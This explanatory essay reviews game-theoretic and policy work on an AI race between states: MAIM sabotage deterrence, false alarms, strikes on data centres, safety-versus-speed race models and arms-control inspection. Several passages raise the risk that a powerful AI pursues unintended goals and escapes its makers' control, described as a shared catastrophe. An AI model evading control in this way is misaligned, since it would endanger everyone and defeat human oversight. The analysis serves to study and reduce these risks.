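AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways observation could fail. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service, or it might miss a new model design that gave China a decisive lead. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing its R1 model, which had cost much less than leading American models.

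False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that one large computing project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 45 bids and wrongly flag 95 ordinary projects, so about two in three alarms would be false.

Spying on a rival's programme can raise tension, because intelligence about the rival's progress can also help the spying state's own laboratories catch up. One defender of MAIM, commenting on an article by its critics, suggested that stealing a model could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that makes its programme look less advanced than it is.

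Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that states would strike early or by mistake even without MAIM. They argue that MAIM at least gives rivals a reason to accept inspections. This answers the charge that MAIM created the problem, but it doesn't show that MAIM's proposals would reduce it. Inspections would raise q. Remote data centres and wider acceptance of sabotage would reduce the losses from an attack, and in the example above, reducing the losses from war without improving visibility tripled the chance of a mistaken attack. States that adopted those two measures before they had reliable inspections could therefore make mistakes more likely.

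### Red lines and small steps

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project grows gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) clearly lacks four of these: an obvious red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether states could keep the ability to retaliate, carry out successful attacks, and keep control of the technology.

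Without an obvious red line, the United States could move towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a response but that add up to a change worth fighting over, as in the earlier example of a gradual shift. China would therefore have to act on a forecast of where the steps were leading, which the United States could dispute.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't require an exact one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to be useful. States could begin with an ambiguous line and clarify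 it through talks. If talks failed, minor sabotage would show that the rival had crossed it.

A recursion is easier to define than to detect. If AI systems do 60 percent of a laboratory's research one year and 90 percent the next, the laboratory is still short of full autonomy, though its research may already be moving much faster. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on an earlier threshold if it proved faster. Because nobody has seen a recursion, an earlier threshold seems safer, though it would also forbid more ordinary research.

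### Sabotage that only causes a delay

A programme can recover from sabotage because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a state can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. In the running example, a three-year delay is worth 1.37 to state 2, about half as much as a permanent stop. The effect on state 1 matters even more for deterrence. If state 1 knew that sabotage would only delay its success by three years, building would still be worth about 2.1 to it, more than four times the cost. To deter state 1, state 2 would have to be able to interfere again whenever the programme recovered.

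Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that deterrence could fail even if sabotage always worked. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it risks little by carrying on. In the example, state 1 loses only the 0.5 it spent on building if its attempt fails, which is why q × s has to be so high. If a failed attempt also brought a penalty of 1, such as a loss of trade, q × s would need to exceed only about 0.61.

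Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might also steer it towards safer ones. They thus accept that MAIM may delay the technology rather than prevent it, and much then depends on how the states use the time.

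Delaney suggests another way sabotage could have a lasting effect. A state that suspected a rival had tampered with its AI systems might be afraid to use them in weapons or military planning, where it would need them for a decisive advantage. Even a false claim of tampering could have this effect.

### Who deters whom

Critics and defenders of MAIM use the same American nuclear threat to support opposite conclusions. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja use the threat to show that vague red lines can work. But if the threat has deterred rivals from attacking the power grid, it may also deter them from attacking data centres, in which case China's threat to sabotage those data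 centres isn't credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. They are right that the saboteur doesn't need a surviving force to strike back with. But the victim may still retaliate, and that prospect raises C. Secrecy lowers C but makes the message less clear. If a training run fails for no known reason, the laboratory may treat it as an accident, and the failure can't show that the rival has crossed a red line.

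Another drawback of sabotage depends on what other countries regard as legitimate. Training an AI model is an ordinary commercial activity today, while firing missiles at a data centre would be an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja describe the pursuit of total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney thinks norms could change but might not do so in time. Cyberattacks depend less on such a change than missile strikes do, because they are already a normal part of relations between rivals.

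The United States might also refuse to accept MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of promising massive retaliation for sabotage, hardening US AI projects and making their progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM without agreed red lines. In Debs and Monteiro's model, hiding progress leads a rival to attack on suspicion, so the strategy depends on the threat of retaliation being strong enough to deter a worried rival.

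### Dispersed computing

MAIM relies on targets that are few, large and hard to protect. Wildeford and Delaney think developers may spread training across many sites or move it underground, and that better algorithms could make large data centres less important. The AI Frontiers essay adds that at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites, are developing leading models. China's closed political system also makes its laboratories harder for foreign spies to penetrate.

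Hendrycks and Khoja point out that defending against every kind of sabotage would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on progress. Defenders of MAIM suggest that states could agree to keep their computing centralised even when it no longer needed to be, so that each could still stop the other's programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies partly on AI-assisted tools for later verification, but the AI Frontiers essay objects that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

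Supporters of MAIM ask states to leave valuable projects exposed to foreign governments. This conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's advice to disperse and harden data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring attacks by making AI companies and their suppliers more resilient. Both sides want to avoid war, but they disagree about which state is more likely to start one. Resilience discourages a rival from attacking, while vulnerability is meant to discourage the leader from making a bid that would provoke an attack.

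### Reasons to strike early

The AI Frontiers essay describes how fear could build on itself. If each state expects to be attacked when its own project nears success, each may decide to attack first. This resembles Schelling's householder and burglar, except that destroying a rival's AI project doesn't by itself destroy the missiles or cyber units the rival could use to retaliate. Striking first therefore protects the attacker's own project only if the rival relied on its AI for much of its attack or defence. In that case, the danger is much closer to the one the gunslingers face.

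A state has a better reason to strike early if it expects to lose the chance later. Once a rival starts moving its computing into protected sites, a strike becomes less likely to succeed, and a state that would have waited for better evidence may act while it still can. Hardening a project may therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja warn against doing it abruptly. They also think that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models.

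If leaders believe that a successful rival will dominate them permanently, they will think missing a real bid is far worse than attacking an ordinary project, and they will act on weaker evidence. This makes false alarms much more dangerous than they would be in a dispute over, say, a border province.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that if uncertainty causes these mistakes, a long wait for the technology could be more dangerous than its arrival. During what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states can't be sure what their rivals can do, what they intend or where their red lines are. The years from 1945 to 1962 were like this, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster, observable development would give rivals consistent expectations. AGI itself might then help leaders foresee how others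 would interpret their actions.

The length of the uncertain period matters. If each year carried a 3 percent chance of an attack caused by a mistake, the total risk would be about 46 percent over twenty years and 14 percent over five. But faster development may make each year more dangerous. If fitting the same progress into five years raised the yearly risk to 12 percent, the total would be about 47 percent. A rapid shift in power also leaves a declining state less time to bargain, as Powell's model shows.

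Kreps's case therefore depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes governments and companies can observe test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs of progress. She suggests auditing hardware and tracking computing and energy use. She admits a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage, so both are tempted to stay secret. A fast race gives each more reason to hide its progress. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

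They also disagree about dates. Kreps assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the uncertain period may already be short, so there is less to gain from shortening it.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

Karl Mueller's chapter considers the options of state 1, which fears an attack on its AI programme. He groups them into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of state 2's calculation. Suppose state 2 thinks there is an even chance that state 1's project is a real bid. It also thinks sabotage has an 80 percent chance of delaying the project by three years, and a delay of that length would be worth 1.37. Sabotage is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.37, or about 0.55, before subtracting its cost.

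To protect its programme, state 1 can defend, hide or harden its facilities, or build spare ones. If this cut the chance of successful sabotage from 80 percent to 20 percent, sabotage would be worth only about 0.14. State 1 must pay for most of this in advance, and a rival can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's means of attack as part of this approach, though these risk escalation.

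State 1 can threaten retaliation that would leave state 2 worse off by more than 0.55. This takes fewer resources than guarding everything, but the threat must be credible, and state 1 must know whom to punish. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a state might hope to hide a smaller attack. Threatening only the rival's own AI programme may not be enough. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its programme to destroy a more advanced one, like a chess player trading a rook for a queen.

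State 1 can make peace look better to its rival by **reassuring** it. It might share technology, be more open about its work or leave its own facilities vulnerable, as proposed under MAIM. If state 2 thought there was only a one-in-four chance that a stronger state 1 would use its power against it, sabotage would again be worth only about 0.14. Mueller thinks reassurance would be hard between the United States and China now, because reputations change slowly and each government tends to notice whatever confirms its suspicions.

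If a covert operation cost state 2 only 0.05, neither protection nor reassurance would be enough on its own in this example, but together they would reduce the operation's value to about 0.03, less than it costs. More generally, Mueller argues that defences deter little when attacking costs almost nothing. He therefore recommends combining the approaches, though some measures conflict, since a state can't be as well protected as possible and also leave itself vulnerable to reassure its rival. He finds fewer drawbacks in better methods of identifying attackers, which make retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who doesn't attack.

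Mueller warns against exaggerated claims for AGI and advises the leading state to reduce obvious weaknesses and talk to its rival about shared risks. He doesn't expect AI to make deterrence fail unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. But small covert attacks, which he considers the hardest to deter, could escalate.

### Planning to attack a rival's data centres

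American analysts have usually asked how China might respond to an American lead. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also considered what the United States might do if China led. His CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026) examines how AGI would affect competition between the two countries. Its summary takes no position on whether or when AGI will emerge.

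Stokes lists options for a state that has fallen behind, including sabotaging the frontrunner's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", since states already tolerate them to some extent. Bombing data centres is the last option, and he considers it the most likely to cause escalation. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he told an online event that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

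Press reactions focused on the bombing. In the magazine Futurism, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the report as a call to begin preparing. Futurism also dismissed AGI as a fantasy that could be used to justify preparations for war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* described the report as treating AGI as inevitable, which doesn't fit the summary. It also asked how the United States could verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. The Bulgarian article *Съветник на Обама* ("Adviser to Obama"), published by Dir.bg, objected that the report doesn't consider how China would respond to bombing.

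The objection about China's response is the most serious, because that response makes up most of C. Suppose that bombing would delay China's programme by three years, a gain of 1.37, but would carry a 5 percent chance of a war that cost the United States twice the value of everything in dispute. The expected cost would be 1, so the United States would need to be at least 73 percent sure that the threat was real and that the attack would work. For a cyberattack with an expected cost of only 0.1, it would need to be only 7 percent sure. By this reasoning, a government could justify a cyberattack on evidence that was very probably wrong.

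TechRadar's question about Chinese attacks on American data centres also applies to Stokes's proposal to prepare. If Chinese officials prepared in the same way, both countries would be deciding how little evidence they needed, and each would know the other was too. Agreeing in advance on what counts as evidence would reduce the danger, but each country would have to show the other more of its programme than it does now.

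## Races in which an accident would harm both sides

So far, a technology that works has been good for the state that builds it and bad for its rival, but some technologies could also go wrong in a way that ruins both. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe recount in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). His colleagues found this very unlikely, but some worried about it until the first test in 1945. The work continued, partly because Americans feared a German bomb. With advanced AI, the main worry is that a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend and that they will be unable to stop it.

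A race for such a technology can end in victory for one side or disaster for both. A state that hurries raises its chance of winning, but also the chance of disaster. How much risk it will accept depends partly on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with disaster.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this choice. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

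Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by k. If the leader chooses safety s, the probability of avoiding disaster, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − k, for an expected payoff of almost s − k. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the fraction of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins safely instead. It therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than k/e, so the leader chooses s = k/e. When e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster to keep its rival from overtaking, while a leader with a lead of 1 takes no risk.

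Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams.

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability between 0 and 2, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Capability between 0 and 1, enmity 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Capability between 0 and 1, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |

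In a race between two teams, a team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of being ahead, and if it is ahead, cutting safety only adds danger. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will take risks, but disaster is likely only when both are weak. If both teams know both capabilities, disaster is likely whenever the two are close, which happens more often. With less enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, knowing both capabilities is safer than each team knowing only its own, though knowing neither is still safest. Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the case where two teams that know no capabilities take no risk, five such teams would accept a 60 percent chance of disaster.

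These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They found that open information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is nearly decisive. Otherwise, states that learn they are far apart relax, and states that learn they are close gain too little from cutting safety. In their main example, open information becomes more dangerous at about the point where a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Benchmark scores make the gaps between AI developers unusually public, so this finding matters for AI if small leads turn out to be decisive.

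Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. The war would explain much of this, so the case fits the model but gives it little support.

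In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because a careful state still loses just as much speed but gets only part of the safety benefit.

### Safer technology and desperate laggards

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states gradually learn how the technology works. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

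Making the technology safer can raise the overall chance of a disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they can settle into a pattern in which neither uses its most powerful version until one of them has mastered the technology. An advance that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though any further improvement would help. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous available pattern of behaviour, so real rivals may do worse.

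They also found that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high and a crude version of the technology has a fair chance of working, the state that is behind will gamble on it. If that state catches up, it can use a version it understands better, and the danger falls. But a state with little hope of winning will not gamble, so the danger rises if it catches up. By this reasoning, export controls on chips could reduce the shared danger if they left a rival with no real chance of winning, but could increase it if the rival were behind and still able to gamble.

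### When the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two states, one of which will reach AGI first. Each state chooses careful or accelerated development. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the careful state's chance is lower. If either accelerates, both bear the expected harm from a disaster.

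Suppose that coming first is worth 1 and coming second is worth nothing, that a careful state has a 0.2 chance of beating a racing one, and that a disaster would do each state harm equal to five times the value of the prize. The table shows a state's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

| What happens | Racing brings a 2 percent chance of disaster | Racing brings a 10 percent chance of disaster |
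|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races and the other is careful | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both race | 0.4 | 0 |
| It is careful and the other races | 0.1 | −0.3 |

When the risk of disaster is 2 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the other state does. At 10 percent, it is a stag hunt, because each state does best by matching the other. Racing against a careful rival raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and the game changes at 6 percent because the expected loss from disaster then equals that gain of 0.3.

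When the risk is higher, a state also needs less trust in its rival to justify restraint. At a 10 percent risk, it should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to be careful. At a 20 percent risk, the threshold falls to 30 percent.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same risks and rewards. If instead one government puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and the other at 2 percent, the second will race regardless, and the first will race because it expects this. Evidence that convinces only one side therefore does not stop the race.

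They also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Even at 2 percent, restraint can last if each state would respond to cheating by racing from then on. If careful and accelerated development bring in the same income in the meantime, this threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below one in three. Above that, a state that cheats is too likely to win before its rival can respond. Restraint may therefore be easier to maintain while AGI is still some way off.

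Philip Root (2026) is less optimistic about repetition. His RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both states end up sabotaging each other. He then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. As with Fearon's gunslingers, the victim of a first strike may be unable to punish the attacker later.

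Root finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous capabilities. The table above shows why this buildup could matter. A 2 percent chance of disaster each year adds up to more than 6 percent in the fourth year and about 18 percent after ten. Two states would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma if they looked only one year ahead, but in a stag hunt if they looked ten years ahead.

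### If the rival will race anyway

In both columns of the table, a state whose rival is racing gains 0.3 by racing too. The risk of disaster does not change this gain because the state faces that risk whether or not it races. David Tan, a finance scholar, calls this the "cancellation effect" and bases *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* on it.

In Tan's model, two equal states are competing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the damage a disaster would do to each state, and π now the probability that the system stays under control. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

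state that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

state that comes second: −(1 − π)D.

A state prefers to go first when πV, the chance of success times the prize, is more than the deployment cost I. The damage from a disaster, D, does not affect this preference. Take a prize of 1, a deployment cost of 0.1, a 15 percent chance of disaster and damage of 10. The state that deploys first can expect −0.75 and the other −1.5, so each would lose less by deploying than by letting its rival do it. If the damage were 1,000, going first would still be better by 0.75.

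Tan calls the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region". With these numbers, the region runs from a prize of about 0.12, where going first becomes better than going second, to about 1.88, where the expected payoff from going first becomes positive. A larger D raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows as the disaster gets worse. Someone who cared about both states equally would not deploy until the prize reached about 3.65, because the disaster would hit both.

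The prospect of a more destructive nuclear war strengthens deterrence, because a state that holds back can expect to survive. But in Tan's race, holding back does not protect a state from an accident in its rival's system.

Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If each believes its own system would have an 85 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 80 percent, this gap adds 0.5 to the advantage of going first when the damage, D, is 10, and 1 when D is 20. Tan therefore doubts that a limited accident would stop the race, since it might convince governments that D is large but would not change the prize.

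Tan therefore looks for ways to change the payoffs. One is to make whoever deploys a system without a safety certificate forfeit a deposit. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the damage a disaster would do to each state, which Tan admits is impossible if the disaster is global ruin. A smaller deposit would still shrink the region. Another way is to share the prize, of which the second state in the example would need a guarantee of about 48 percent. This brings back the commitment problem, since nobody could force the winner to share it.

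### If restraint can pay

The philosophers Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the effect of a worse disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

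In the model, a safe victory is worth 1. Defeat by a rival that stays in control of its system is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster is worth −C. Each state either races, accepting a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing makes a state faster, but luck also affects who wins.

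If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays little part, two equally capable states will both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each will pause even if its rival races.

Since defeat is worth 0 here, C measures how much worse a disaster would be than defeat. When C is 1.6, the gap between defeat and disaster is 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory. A government that thought subjugation was as bad as extinction would set C to 0 and race.

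With a damage of 10 and a 15 percent chance of disaster, racing was the better choice in Tan's model, but pausing is the better choice here because the assumptions differ.

| | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if a state holds back | Its rival deploys | Its rival may also hold back, or may race and still lose |
| Who determines the chance of disaster | Nobody, since it is the same whoever wins | The winner, since it is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused |
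| Effect of a worse disaster | Racing stays rational and becomes more wasteful | Pausing becomes more attractive |
| Choice when the rival is racing and the damage is 10 | Race | Pause |

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of beating a rival that races, and if it wins there is no disaster. This makes pausing slightly better than racing, with a payoff of −1.04 against −1.08. The 18 percent figure is the weakest part of the argument because it seems high for a state that has really stopped work. If the chance is lower, the threshold for pausing alone rises steeply.

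| Chance that a pausing state beats a racing one | Both pause if each expects it of the other when C is above | Each pauses whatever the other does when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 32 percent | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 18 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5 percent | 2.2 | 53 |

As the chance in the left column approaches zero, the threshold in the right column rises without limit, and a state whose rival is racing always races, as Tan claims. The threshold for a mutual pause changes far less, so the case for an agreed moratorium depends much less on this chance than the case for pausing alone does.

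Tan's result doesn't rule out an agreed pause either, because the states in his model can't choose one. He says his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because they model the choice before the race begins, while he models a race already under way. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the United States and China can still choose. Tan takes their acceleration as a fact. But a state that is racing now can still slow down later, unless it is so close to deployment that a rival would have no time to react.

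Now suppose the race is unequal, and one state would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both chose the same pace. Once C is above about 1.4, that state will pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. Its rival will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, much as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up afterwards. These show growing concern, but none required a government to give up a lead. The signs from Washington are mixed at best. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the administration's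 promise to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race.

### Do the reasons for racing also count against it?

The case for an American crash programme to build superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both premises for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous for three reasons.

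The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence would put rivals at America's mercy, they have reason to attack the American programme before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to hide the programme, but projects of that size are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they were confident enough of winning, but then the race would be so close that no one would have time to spare for safety.

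A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as threatening to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if the premises are true. A lasting military advantage would probably require AI to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up or intervene, which would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

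Even a system that stayed under control could end democracy in the country that built it. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A secret, hurried programme would leave the public little say in how the system was used.

One analysis concludes that the race is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to refrain if its rival refrains and to race if its rival races. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that refrains gets 0. With those numbers, a state should refrain if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to refrain.

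The best objection to this argument comes from an example its proponents give. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence, so that building one carries a 10 percent risk of ruin. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as ruin. A government that cares only about survival will then build it, because not building is riskier. Both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, which is a reason to seek an agreement, but that doesn't mean either should hold back without one. To change the American decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 percent.

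Katzke and Futerman could reply that the example leaves out the risk of war. If an American programme also had more than a one in nine chance of provoking a war as bad as defeat, its total risk would exceed 20 percent, and the United States would do better to refrain even without an agreement. Much therefore depends on how likely rivals are to attack. Rendall and colleagues mostly doubt that they would, but point out that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a race could make an existing dispute more dangerous.

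Governments may worry less about the threat to democracy than Katzke and Futerman suggest, because the leaders who decide whether to race might gain power at home. They would then resemble the ruling faction in Powell's model, which profits from a war its country would be better off avoiding.

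## What makes an agreement between rivals credible

Rivals are often better off if both hold back than if they race, but neither will hold back unless it expects the other to keep its word. In Powell's model, a state that will be stronger next year has no reason to honour this year's terms. An agreement can address this by limiting how much stronger that state becomes, or by making it lose more than it gains if it breaks its promise. Either way, the other side must be able to detect cheating.

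### Bargaining over the shift itself

In the running example, state 1's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7. State 2 attacks because state 1 cannot compensate it for the jump. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why state 1 would not offer to become less powerful. States often negotiate over weapons programmes and troop positions. In most models of war, however, power changes by itself.

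Suppose state 1 agrees to give up a quarter of the shift, so that its chance of winning rises only to 0.6. It would then expect 4.8 from fighting next year, which leaves state 2 up to 5.2, worth 4.68 now. Adding this year's income of 1, waiting is worth up to 5.68 to state 2, slightly more than the 5.6 it expects from attacking. State 1 gets 4.32 instead of the 2.4 it could expect from war.

Chadefaux's model has two periods. In each, one state proposes a division of some territory and of the resources that will decide the odds in the next period. When both states know all the model's parameters, war never happens in equilibrium, however large or sudden the shift in power would have been. The agreement does not depend on a promise about future shares, because the state that would have gained power has given up the strength it would need to demand more. The model's short horizon helps, since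 that state has no time to rebuild what it gave away.

Chadefaux gives several examples of such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. In 1922, when the United States was on course to overtake the British fleet, five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German heavy industry under a common authority. It could not force a government to obey, but it could fine members and give early warning of rearmament.

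Chadefaux suspects there were many more cases, because a state that expects trouble may decide not to build. This is plausible but hard to test, since a state may also hold back because it lacks money or interest.

Bargaining over power can fail because some kinds of strength, such as training, morale and knowledge, cannot be handed over. Chadefaux argues that these matter mainly in combination with material things, which can be. A government could delete an AI model, but its scientists would still know how to train another, so a limit would have to apply to something like chips or electricity.

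Strength may also change only in large steps. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, so any available concession may be too small to satisfy the declining state or so large that it endangers the rising state instead. In the running example, state 1 could still abandon the whole programme in return for a larger share, because its chance of winning would stay at 0.3. This would be harder if the programme also supported its existing defences.

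The mechanism weakens when the disputed good is a source of power, as territory and economic growth are. The declining state then asks for a large share now in order to stay strong later. A patient rising state can agree, since its growth will win back what it concedes, but an impatient one refuses. Fearon found that such bargaining always succeeds when the two states are equally patient, and Chadefaux showed that it can fail when they are not. He suggests that the most dangerous pair might be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, though he admits that a government's patience is hard to observe. AI produces both income and military strength, so this problem is likely to apply to it.

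A concession to one rival also weakens a state against all its other rivals. State 1 gains 1.92 by limiting the shift, so it will refuse if it would lose more than that in its dealings with third countries. Leaders may also face retaliation at home. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed another naval agreement in 1930, an assassin tried to kill him.

### How much inspection a state can afford

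A limit on power is worth little if state 1 can break it in secret. In the earlier example of a hidden programme, the two states would have had another 2.0 to share if state 1 could have made its work visible, which it could do by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

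In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that agrees not to arm receives a larger share, which it loses if its rival catches it cheating. The deal must be transparent enough for the rival to trust it, but secure enough that the rival doesn't exploit what it learns by attacking or by gaining the upper hand in an arms race. They find that if security weren't a problem, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would be no better off than if there had been no deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming in the meantime.

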